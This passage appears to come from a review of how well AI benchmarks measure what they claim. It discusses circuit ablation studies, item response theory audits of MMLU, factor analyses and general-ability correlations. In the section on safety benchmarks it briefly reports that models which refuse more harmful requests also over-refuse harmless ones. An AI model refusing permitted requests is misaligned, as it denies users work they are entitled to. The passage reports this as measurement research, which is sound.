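The size of the parts also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits, small subsets of a model's parts that are responsible for a behaviour. They studied five small models on six tasks, from addition to the science questions in the ARC benchmark, with 1,000 examples per task. They found the most important 10% of parts for each example and defined a task's circuit as the parts that made this top 10% in at least half of the examples.

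Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but by 29.4 points more when they consisted of individual neurons. Kim and colleagues zeroed single weights, which are smaller than neurons, so their ablations may be more specific than the 0.7-point difference suggests.

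The profile in the table might also look quite different with another importance score. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods to find circuits, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuits for two different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56, when the same method was used for both.

Comparing these results with the effects of random damage would help with all of this, but the comparison must be made separately for each model. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), removing attention heads with identified roles hurt Qwen3 models much more than removing random heads did. A Mistral model deteriorated sharply in both cases. If Kim and colleagues' Mistral model is similarly sensitive, its profile could mostly reflect general damage.

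A score near zero doesn't prove that a benchmark makes no use of an ability, because a model that loses one route to an answer may take another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. Some abilities do collapse when researchers remove enough of the right parts. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on one set of deduction problems fell close to chance after the removal of the attention heads that mattered most for three reasoning roles, at most eight per role.

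All three models in Benchmark Profiling date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues needed eight large GPUs for about 25 minutes to compute importance scores for one ability, and they expect bigger models to require memory-saving techniques. Only the developer of a closed model could compute these scores for it. A profile also reflects how one particular model answers a benchmark, so a profile from Llama 3.1 8B is weak evidence of how a frontier model answers the same questions.

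### From whole benchmarks to single items

Even a perfect profile would describe a benchmark only as a whole. If accuracy on GSM8K falls by 3 points, 3% of the answers may have changed from right to wrong, or 10% may have become wrong while 7% became right. Researchers need to know which answers changed and why to tell whether a total score mixes recall, computation and guessing.

Two published answers to GSM8K questions show that different failures can lower a model's average score by the same amount. In Kim and colleagues' example, a woman walks for 5 minutes in every hour of an eight-hour day, and the question asks how long she walks over five days. The damaged model converts eight hours to 480 minutes, multiplies by 5 twice, and answers 12,000 instead of 200. Its multiplication is correct, but it combines the quantities in the wrong way. In Merullo and colleagues' example, the edited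 model writes the same reasoning as the original but adds 20 + 80 + 160 sheep incorrectly, giving 220 instead of 260.

Li and Subramani's results suggest that variation between items is common. The neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit. Noise in the scoring method may explain part of this low overlap, but the result fits the idea that questions under one label can rely on different parts of a model.

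In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for a circuit for each individual question. For a multiple-choice question from MMLU or ARC, they scored the connections inside a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using the question and nine rewordings of it. They kept whichever of the ten resulting circuits best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original question. On MMLU, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of that behaviour on average. Circuits found using only the original question needed about half of the connections to do as well.

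A simpler part of Wu and Barez's method may be more useful for judging validity. To score the connections, they also ran the model on a version of each question without its key information. On one marketing question, the correct option's probability exceeded the average wrong option's by 0.96 with the full question and by 0.53 without the key information. On another, removing that information increased the gap from 0.17 to 0.39. Wu and Barez mention a preference for certain answer positions as a possible cause of the first result. Whatever the cause, a correct answer to either question is poor evidence that the model knows marketing.

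*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also analyzes individual items. It uses the activity of ten attention heads in Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, to predict how accurately people answer each everyday reasoning scenario in a set. It also compares the effects of removing such heads with those of removing random ones. However, it studies the resemblance between people and models rather than the validity of a benchmark.

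No study seems to have used item-by-item ablations or circuits to judge whether a benchmark's total score measures one capability. The tools to try this exist, at least for small open models. Interpreting the results would be harder, because an evaluator with a list of 5,000 connections would still have to work out whether the model had recalled the answer, computed it or guessed.

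## Does difficulty come from the same source throughout a benchmark?

Ablating a model or tracing its circuits requires access to its parameters, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Right and wrong answers are much easier to collect, and public leaderboards hold millions of them. Psychometricians have long used such data to test hypotheses about what makes items hard. If some items in a benchmark were hard because of long calculations and others because of obscure facts, the total score would probably mix at least two abilities.

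Several teams have tried this on MMLU and other benchmarks and found signs that items in one benchmark can be hard for different reasons. But the evidence from MMLU is much weaker than the abstract of its best-known audit suggests.

### Explanatory item models

An ordinary IRT analysis gives each item a difficulty but doesn't explain it. In 1973 the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer proposed treating difficulty as a sum of contributions from an item's features, such as the mental operations it requires. Loe and colleagues used this approach on their number puzzles. In a common two-step version, the analyst estimates each item's difficulty $b_i$ from the responses and then fits a regression:

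$$b_i = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k X_{ki} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_{ki}$ is the value of feature $k$ for item $i$, the slope $\beta_k$ is the change in difficulty when that feature rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the item's difficulty not explained by the features.

To test whether the same features matter in two parts of a benchmark, the analyst adds a marker $G_i$, which is 1 for items in one part and 0 for the rest:

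$$b_i = \beta_0 + \alpha G_i + \sum_k (\beta_k + \delta_k G_i) X_{ki} + \varepsilon_i$$

The term $\alpha$ allows one part to be harder overall. If every $\delta_k$ is zero, each feature has the same effect in both parts. Suppose instead that each extra calculation step adds 0.5 to the difficulty of physics items but doesn't affect the difficulty of law items. Then $\delta$ for calculation steps is 0.5, and a total over both subjects combines physics scores that depend on the number of calculation steps with law scores that don't.

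### Nine features of MMLU questions

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied this method to the answers that 1,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard gave to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They split the benchmark as its designers do, into 3,153 STEM questions from 19 subjects and 10,889 questions from 38 other subjects. They expected STEM questions to require more reasoning and the others more recall, though they admitted that the division is imperfect. College biology, a STEM subject, requires a lot of recall, and formal logic, a non-STEM subject, requires chains of inference.

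A program computed nine features from the wording of each question, ignoring the answer options. To measure the most ambitious feature, reasoning depth, it linked words that signal an operation, weighted each by how demanding the operation is supposed to be (1 for a conjunction, 4 for a causal conditional), and found the chain with the highest total weight.

The slopes below are in standard deviations, so a slope of 0.10 means that questions one standard deviation higher on a feature were 0.10 standard deviations harder, with the other features held constant. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the two parts, adjusted because making nine comparisons raises the chance of a false positive.

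| Feature of the question | Slope in STEM | Slope elsewhere | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | 0.073 | 0.115 | 1.00 |
| Number of operation words | 0.088 | −0.010 | 0.46 |
| Distance between grammatically linked words | 0.102 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| Depth of the sentence's grammatical tree | −0.037 | 0.012 | 0.84 |
| Rarity of the words | 0.047 | −0.010 | 0.46 |
| Share of named entities | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
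| Concreteness of the words | −0.021 | 0.078 | 0.46 |
| Nesting of meaning | 0.035 | 0.055 | 1.00 |
| Negation | −0.033 | −0.038 | 1.00 |

Only the share of named entities has a clearly different effect in the two parts. Paquin and Jain suggest that entities in STEM questions act as constraints the model must work through, while elsewhere they act as cues that help recall. But a helpful cue should make questions easier, and the slope outside STEM is zero, not negative. The STEM result may also have a simpler explanation. The standard English models in spaCy, the software that tagged the entities, label numbers, quantities and dates as entities along with names. Unless Paquin and Jain filtered these out, a STEM question with a high share of named entities may just contain a lot of numbers.

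The table gives little support to the abstract's claim that MMLU mainly tests factual retrieval. Paquin and Jain used word rarity and named entities to measure how much a question relies on recall, but both measures have larger slopes in STEM, where they expected reasoning to matter more. Reasoning depth, their main measure of inference, has almost the same effect in both parts, with unstandardized slopes of 0.060 and 0.062.

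### How strong is the difference?

The answer depends heavily on whether MMLU's questions are treated as independent. Questions within a subject share topics, sources and format, so Paquin and Jain estimate that the effective sample size is closer to the 57 subjects than to the 14,042 questions. When they treated the questions as independent, the chance of seeing such large differences across all nine slopes if none existed was about 2 in $10^{25}$. Allowing for clustering by subject raised it to about 0.0009, and a resampling test better suited to so few clusters raised it to 0.060, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The number of individual features with a significant difference fell from five to one.

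The features also explain very little of the variation in difficulty. On questions left out of the fitting, they accounted for 3.3% of it across the whole benchmark, 7.3% within STEM and 3.6% outside STEM. A question's subject alone accounted for 13.5%. The difference between STEM and the other subjects may be due to chance, because random groups of 19 subjects produced a gap that large about 8% of the time.

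Paquin and Jain argue that 3.3% is better than it looks, because most of the difficulty can't be predicted from the text. A regression on the output of a small language encoder, which read both the question and the options, explained 12.7% of the variation in difficulty. They call this a ceiling, but adding the subject labels raised it to 16.0%, so 12.7% is only what one method achieved. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GSM8K, an encoder trained to predict difficulty explained 36% of the variation, while one without such training explained 20%. Paquin and Jain's encoder had no such training, so a better predictor might well beat their ceiling.

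### One ability or two?

Paquin and Jain also fitted an IRT model that gives each language model two abilities, one for STEM questions and one for the rest. Across the 1,000 models, the two abilities correlated at 0.965. The researchers emphasize that this is below 1 and that using two abilities improved predictions of held-out responses.

The improvement is real but tiny, at 243.6 nats (a unit of log-probability) over 703,696 responses, or about 0.00035 nats each. If a statistical model with one ability gave the actual response a probability of 70%, the one with two abilities would typically give it about 70.02%. For 83.5% of the language models, the two abilities differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Some differed more, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its other ability.

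Dividing the benchmark more finely shows more variety. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, estimated a separate ability for each of 56 MMLU subjects, using 4,272 models from the same leaderboard, and compared each with a general trait. The ranking of models on college biology correlated with the general ranking at 0.997, and the ranking on virology at 0.981. The correlation was 0.886 for high school mathematics and only 0.442 for college mathematics. The STEM category therefore combines college biology, which ranks models almost exactly as history or psychology does, with college mathematics, which ranks them differently. That probably helps explain why Paquin and Jain's two abilities are so similar.

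Some of the gap for college mathematics may be noise, because most of the questions were hard for these models, and when models guess, their ranking is more or less random. The leaderboard's prompt also ended with "Answer:", which left no room for a chain of thought. The results therefore reflect what models can do in about one forward pass, and the mathematics results might be quite different if the models could write out their work.

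### Choosing a model from the total score

The audit's most practical claim is that someone who picks models for STEM work by total MMLU score will often pick the wrong ones. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 11 (22%) were not among the top 50 on STEM questions.

But any smaller set of questions will reorder the models somewhat. When Paquin and Jain drew random sets of questions as large as the STEM part, 14.4% of the top 50 models were displaced, or about seven. When they drew random sets of whole subjects, the figure was 22.4%. By this measure, STEM is no more distinctive than an arbitrary selection of subjects, so they describe STEM's 22% as a drawback for users and not as separate evidence for two abilities. Small differences in rank also mean little. Seven pairs of duplicate models had almost identical total scores, yet the two models in a pair typically ranked three places apart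 on STEM, and one pair ranked 23 places apart.

### Guessing and reasoning depth

Paquin and Jain also tested whether strong models lose more accuracy than weak ones as a question's reasoning depth increases. They measured the slope of each model's performance on STEM questions as depth increased, and found that performance fell more steeply for more able models. The correlation between ability and slope was −0.772.

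Most of this was an effect of guessing. On a four-option question, a weak model that already scores close to 25% has almost no room to fall, so its line is flat whatever the question demands. To measure this effect, Paquin and Jain simulated responses with a guessing floor but no tendency for depth to hurt strong models more. The same analysis gave a correlation of −0.899 on the simulated responses, stronger than the real one. Among the better half of the models, the simulated correlation was −0.119 and the real one −0.397, so guessing could not explain all of the correlation there.

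They therefore put the effect of depth directly into the IRT formula with a 25% guessing floor, replacing $a(\theta - b)$ with

$$a_i(\theta_j - b_i) + (\gamma_0 + \gamma_1\theta_j)W_i$$

where $W_i$ is the question's reasoning depth in standard deviations. The estimates were −0.300 for $\gamma_0$ and −0.086 for $\gamma_1$. Suppose an average model and one with an ability of 1 each have a 62.5% chance on questions of average depth. With one standard deviation more depth, the average model's chance falls to 56.9% and the stronger model's to 55.4%. Paquin and Jain rightly call this interaction modest.

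A negative $\gamma_1$ may not be about reasoning either. Collecting the terms that contain $\theta_j$ gives $(a_i + \gamma_1 W_i)\theta_j$, so a negative $\gamma_1$ means only that success rises a little less sharply with ability on deeper questions. Success also rises less sharply with ability on ambiguous or badly written questions. If the analysis also estimates a separate $a_i$ for every question, $\gamma_1$ is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in discrimination using the responses alone, so the result depends on the statistical assumptions.

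The depth measure has only weak support. On GSM8K, its correlation with the annotated number of calculation steps was 0.155 after adjusting for length. On the MATH dataset, it did not track human difficulty ratings at all after the same adjustment. The measure gives its highest weight to typeset symbols such as integrals, but MMLU almost always writes these in plain text, so the program misses some of the hardest mathematics in the benchmark.

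### Letting the answers group the items

Explanatory models can only test features that someone has thought of. Item factor analysis starts from the responses instead and looks for groups of items that the same models tend to get right. In a typical version, the log-odds that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly are

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = d_i + \sum_k a_{ik}\theta_{jk}$$

where $d_i$ is how easy the item is, each $\theta_{jk}$ is one of several abilities, and the loading $a_{ik}$ is how much the item depends on that ability. The analyst then has to work out from the items what each ability might be.

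*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses this approach on Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tests. One item states that sheep, cats and wolves all fear mice, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. This is supposed to test basic deduction. The roughly 1,000 items fell into three clusters, shown here with the number of items that had each animal as the correct answer:

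| Cluster | Cat | Mouse | Sheep | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 221 | 225 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0 | 326 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 240 | 0 |

The clusters almost perfectly match the answer key, with all but nine items in the same cluster as most others that have the same answer. Wolf items and sheep items require the same deduction, so there would be no reason for them to separate if models differed only in how well they deduce. Apparently the models differ in which animals they favour when they are unsure, perhaps because a wolf is a more natural thing to fear than a sheep. A model that always answered "wolf" would score about a third on this test without deducing anything. A fixed bias also gave Llama 2 70B a nearly perfect score on the faux pas test, but here the bias can be seen in the responses without anyone having to suspect it first.

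The researchers applied the same method to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found four factors. They gave GPT-5 the 100 items that depended most on each factor, asked it to name the ability involved, and edited the names by hand. The final names were multi-step quantitative modelling, recall with simple reasoning, conceptual understanding, and case-based judgement. Questions from a single subject, such as physics, could depend on different factors. As the researchers had expected, scores on the quantitative items correlated with scores on both a graduate science test and an olympiad mathematics test. Scores on the recall and conceptual items correlated less strongly with both.

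The split between quantitative questions and the rest is fairly convincing, and it fits Xie and colleagues' analysis, where mathematics also stood apart. The other labels are harder to accept. The example for conceptual understanding asks what "hypothesis testing" means and the example for recall asks which instruments the Federal Reserve uses, but a student could answer both from a textbook glossary. In a matching analysis of MMLU, the example for case-based judgement asks which statements about a particular paper on web security are false, which looks more like recall. The researchers describe the GPT-5 labels as exploratory. Factor analysis can show that models that do well on one group of items don't always do well on another, but the labels are guesses about the processing those items require.

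### Hard questions with wrong answers

Some items are hard only because they are flawed. In Xie and colleagues' analysis, 2,589 MMLU items (19.6%) had a discrimination of zero, so a model's ability made no difference to its predicted chance of success. On average, only 17.1% of models answered these items correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models must therefore have disproportionately chosen particular wrong options, or right options that the answer key marks as wrong. These items were especially common in a few subjects, including virology, college chemistry and abstract algebra.

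Some items are statistically difficult because their answer keys are wrong. Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 MMLU items with an earlier expert review, which had flagged 374 of them as faulty. The flagged items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. On GSM8K, Cui and colleagues found that contradictory or mistaken reference answers affected only about 1% of questions but made them 3.7 units harder. An evaluator who selects the items with the highest statistical difficulty in order to find the most demanding ones will therefore collect many faulty items.

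### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

Even without errors, a total score depends on how many items a benchmark has at each level of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat this as a mathematical problem. They place each item at a difficulty $z_i$ between 0 and 1. If a model succeeds on items of difficulty $z$ with probability $s(z)$, its expected score on $n$ items is

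$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i)$$

Two models that do equally well on easy items but very differently on hard ones will look similar on a benchmark with mostly easy items. Sun and colleagues measure how far a benchmark's item difficulties are from a target distribution using the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average change in difficulty needed to match the target. They prove that if the performance gap between two models changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty, then the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap under the target distribution by at most $L \times W_1$. For MATH-500, the $W_1$ from an even spread of difficulty is 0.164. If $L$ were 0.5, the measured gap between two models could be off by up to 8.2 percentage points, enough to reverse a five-point lead.

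Of 25 benchmarks, ten were at least 0.10 from an even spread. Eight had at least one empty gap covering a tenth or more of the difficulty scale. The largest gap in the 2024 AIME covers 17.9% of the scale, and a model could improve greatly within that range without any change in its score. Sun and colleagues make clear that an even spread is only a default for when nobody has said which difficulties matter. Whether a spread is even also depends on the scale. If the hardest item sets the top end, a single item with a wrong answer key could stretch the scale and leave a large gap below that item.

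The main limitation for construct validity is that $s(z)$ depends only on difficulty. Suppose a model solves 80% of recall items and 40% of two-step items, all at the same difficulty. It scores 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 70% on one with three recall items for every two-step item. The distribution of difficulty is identical in both cases, so neither of Sun and colleagues' measures would change. Their method for filling gaps has a similar limitation. It uses a language model to rewrite items until they reach a target difficulty, and a rewritten item could reach that target by requiring a different kind of processing from its neighbours.

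### Many items, few independent models

All of these analyses rely on statistical methods designed for human tests, which usually have many more test-takers than questions, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have many more questions than models. Sun and colleagues used only 12 models to estimate difficulty on most of their benchmarks, though they ran several attempts per item and checked that leaving out any one model made little difference.

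Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four ways of estimating IRT models on simulated responses, for which they knew the true difficulties and abilities. They based the simulations on six well-known benchmarks and tested 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled better could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites these simulations as a reason to check whether each new method can recover known item values with realistic numbers of models and items.

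Many of the thousand models in the MMLU audit are closely related. Paquin and Jain count 869 distinct models but only 50 combinations of base family and size. In Xie and colleagues' larger sample, about 98% of the models were community variants of other models. When Paquin and Jain randomly split their thousand models in half, the difficulty estimates from the two halves had a correlation of 0.992, but each half contained relatives of the models in the other. The correlation between estimates from 99 older models and 606 newer ones was 0.832, compared with about 0.967 expected if they differed only because of noise. So which questions are hard depends partly on the generation of models, and all the models in these samples are years older than the current frontier.

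Difficulty also depends on the model family. Paquin and Jain compared Mixtral models with Llama models of similar overall ability and found a moderate or large difference in the chance of success on 42.9% of MMLU items. For Yi models, it was 30.2% of items. Questions that are easy for one family and hard for another of equal ability are promising places to look for different processing, although a fact missing from a base model's training data would also make a question harder for every model derived from it.

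Paquin and Jain also tried to estimate the difficulties and the effects of the nine features in a single model, which would have included the uncertainty in the difficulties in the final result. They report that this failed. When they ran the fitting longer, two of the nine differences between STEM and the rest changed sign. Their main results therefore come from the two-step version, which treats the estimated difficulties as exact.

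### Changing the questions

A correlation between a feature and difficulty doesn't show that the feature makes questions hard, so Cui and colleagues also edited questions. They first showed a language model groups of easy and hard questions, asked it to suggest how the groups differed, and kept the suggestions that best predicted the difficulty of other questions. On unseen questions, these features explained 37% of the variation in difficulty on GSM8K and 58% on a set of logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, but only 9% on WinoGrande. One of the best predictors on GSM8K was whether intermediate results feed into later calculations, as they do in about half the questions.

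They then changed one feature at a time. For example, one question asks for the total cost of shorts, trousers and shoes, and its edited version adds three shirts at $15 each. On GSM8K, edits meant to make questions harder lowered the average accuracy of 17 small and medium-sized models from 45.0% to 29.8%. Edits meant to make other questions easier raised it from 25.6% to 57.8%. The loss of memorized answers can't be the main reason for these changes, because both kinds of edit produce unfamiliar questions but only one kind lowered accuracy. The gain from easier versions may be somewhat inflated if rewriting a question also corrected a faulty answer key.

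This is much better evidence about the source of difficulty than a regression on existing questions, but it still doesn't identify the process. A model might fail the version with shirts because it has to do another multiplication, loses track of which price belongs to which garment, or has a longer prompt to read. The obvious step isn't always the one that fails. In Li and colleagues' long parity stories, most errors came from recalling the wrong name.

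Response data also have a more basic limit. Suppose half of a group of models answer the Oslo question by linking the 1994 Games directly to Oslo, and the other half go through Norway. If both halves succeed equally often, the pattern of right and wrong answers won't show which models used which method. Factor analysis also can't detect a shortcut that all models use equally well, because it works only on differences between models. The bAbI bias was visible because some models leaned towards wolves and others towards sheep. If they had all leaned towards wolves to the same degree, the wolf items would just have looked easy, and an evaluator would have had to swap the animals in the stories to find out why.

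## If scores on different benchmarks rise together, does it matter how the answers are reached?

If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on most others, one could argue that a score predicts much of what a buyer or regulator wants to know, whether the model recalled its answers or computed them. Similarly, mercury and infrared thermometers work on different principles, but someone choosing a coat doesn't need to know which one gave the reading.

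If scores on different benchmarks rise together, how models reach their answers matters little for predicting how ordinary models will rank on familiar kinds of test. But the correlation does little to show that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. If scores on knowledge tests and reasoning tests always move together, neither score is good evidence about knowledge or reasoning in particular. The predictions also depend on the next model resembling earlier ones.

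### The case for one general score

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, and proposed that a general factor, *g*, underlies them. He later added the principle of the indifference of the indicator, which holds that any test can measure *g*, whatever its content, if it correlates strongly enough with *g*.

Language models show a similar pattern. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, slightly below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Scores on the two halves of MMLU also rise together, with a correlation of 0.965.

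Averaging several benchmarks makes the prediction better still. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at $r$, the average of $n$ of them accounts for this share of the variation in another one:

$$R^2 = \frac{n r^2}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If every pair of benchmarks correlates at $r = 0.79$, one benchmark accounts for 62% of the variation in another, and the average of eleven accounts for 77% of the variation in a twelfth. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found the same 77% in real data from 12 benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu left out four of the benchmarks, one at a time, and the mean of the other eleven accounted for an average of 77% of the variation in the one left out. The match is this close partly by luck, since real benchmarks don't all correlate equally, but a single general score clearly accounts for much of the variation in benchmark results.

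Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension fits 39 benchmarks very well, though it doesn't explain all the variation in scores. Epoch AI jokingly calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, whose results have a recognizable profile.

### Do reasoning tests agree with each other more than with knowledge tests?

If benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described this kind of check for psychological tests in 1959. Convergent validity means that measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs agree less.

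Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the check to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a common label, such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too close together and four on which scores depended on following the answer format. In bAbI, one of the latter four, the instructions were to reply with a single word, although 52 of the 1,000 items needed two, such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on those items.

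On the remaining 48 benchmarks, the labels made no difference to how well capability tests agreed. With summarization excluded, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label differed from the average between those with different labels by 0.00. The difference stayed within 0.01 of zero when the team analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

An analysis of right and wrong answers to individual items gave the same result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted one IRT model with a shared ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then used AUROC to compare how well the two models predicted held-out answers. Using separate abilities raised AUROC by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks therefore had slightly less in common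 than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

The test setup may have narrowed the gap between the labels. The team prompted models to answer most multiple-choice benchmarks with only a letter, with an initial limit of five tokens, and to give only the final answer on MATH. Most of the models therefore had little or no room to reason in writing, except on GSM8K, where they could give a short solution. Written reasoning helps with mathematics far more than with recall, so the two labels might well separate more if every model could use it.

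Safety benchmarks showed a different pattern. Scores on those with the same label often agreed poorly. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so refusal and over-refusal scores had an average correlation of −0.42 when both were scored so that higher was better. A model's general ability doesn't determine how it responds to a request it could fulfil.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from their format. In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between scoring by an AI judge and all other methods, the effect of the label disappeared. This result is less striking because AI judges scored all but one of the refusal tests and none of the other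 benchmarks, which made format and label nearly the same thing.

### BenchMIRT and its two dimensions

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analyzes individual questions instead of relying on benchmark labels. Ai2 collected the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. It then fitted an item response theory (IRT) model with several abilities, without specifying which benchmark belonged to which group. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

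The table gives the correlation between models' scores on six of the benchmarks and their estimated abilities on each dimension:

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
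| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge, with reversed scoring | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The minus signs in the safety column are probably arbitrary. Reversing a dimension's direction in this kind of analysis doesn't change the fit, so HarmBench's −0.90 means that it is closely tied to the safety dimension, not that safer models do worse on it.

WMDP's −0.89 instead results from how Ai2 scores it. Ai2 counts a wrong answer or a refusal as the desired response, because the questions concern knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. A model that answers 70% correctly therefore scores 30%. With ordinary scoring, the correlation would be +0.89, higher than for GPQA or MATH. WMDP ranks these models much as a general test of ability would, and its correlation with the safety dimension is not statistically significant.

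BBQ is supposed to measure bias, but its scores also rise with general reasoning ability. A typical item describes two people and asks which one did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is that it can't be determined. A model may choose a person because of a stereotype or because it failed to notice that the information was missing. Desai and colleagues, with different models and methods, likewise found that BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In this case, a strong correlation with reasoning scores is evidence against interpreting BBQ as a measure of bias.

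BenchMIRT predicted with 79% accuracy whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average score on the benchmark. But BenchMIRT also used an estimate of each question's difficulty. An IRT model with a single ability would too, so the comparison doesn't show that the second dimension improved the predictions.

Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce dimensions other than these two. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models and found three groups of abilities within eight safety benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few even for HarmBench alone, but could not identify what the additional dimensions represented. BenchMIRT puts MMLU-Pro and MATH on the same dimension, so it doesn't separate recall from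 calculation, but a finer analysis of similar data might.

### Size and release date

Among children aged four to twelve, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, but height does not measure vocabulary. Benchmark scores could rise together for a similar reason, since newer and larger models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason.

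Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate ability from size. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and rose with the number of parameters. Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for size and built a structured capabilities model that includes size explicitly:

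$$f_j = w \log n_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad b_j = L f_j + e_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of parameters in model $j$, and $f_j$ lists its capabilities. The weights $w$ determine how much each capability grows with size, while $\varepsilon_j$ allows models of the same size to differ. The loadings $L$ connect the capabilities to the task scores $b_j$, and $e_j$ is the error specific to each task. Kearns also transformed the scores to account for guessing and for accuracy levelling off near 100%.

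In this version, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory. However, a version with transformed scores but no information about size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore split the dominant factor, and including size changed almost nothing.

A simpler calculation in the same thesis is better evidence about the effect of model size. Kearns predicted each task's scores from the number of parameters, then correlated the prediction errors across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the tendency for scores to rise together, but much of it remains, perhaps because models of the same size differ in the amount and quality of their training data.

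The structured model also predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis with a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 compared with 1.47). The difference was far from significant ($p$ = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

The smallest of the three factors may be the most relevant to processing. It loaded on tasks that involve keeping track of a changing state, such as following objects as people swap them, much like the shuffled cups problem. The leaderboard scored the answer letter to which a model assigned the highest probability, so no model could write out its steps. Only the largest models scored high on this factor, which is roughly what one would expect if long sequences place a special demand on a single forward pass. A total score would obscure this pattern because the other two factors account for more of the variation in scores.

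### When two tests of validity disagree

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything beyond general ability. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting). Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, which uses tasks from real occupations. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data.

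The structural test checked for a separate factor behind the economic benchmarks. A common rule keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much variation it captures, is larger than random data would usually produce. The second factor had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, so the rule kept only the general factor. Release date accounted for about half of the general factor's variation. Adjusting for date appeared to weaken the factor, but the estimate was too uncertain to be sure.

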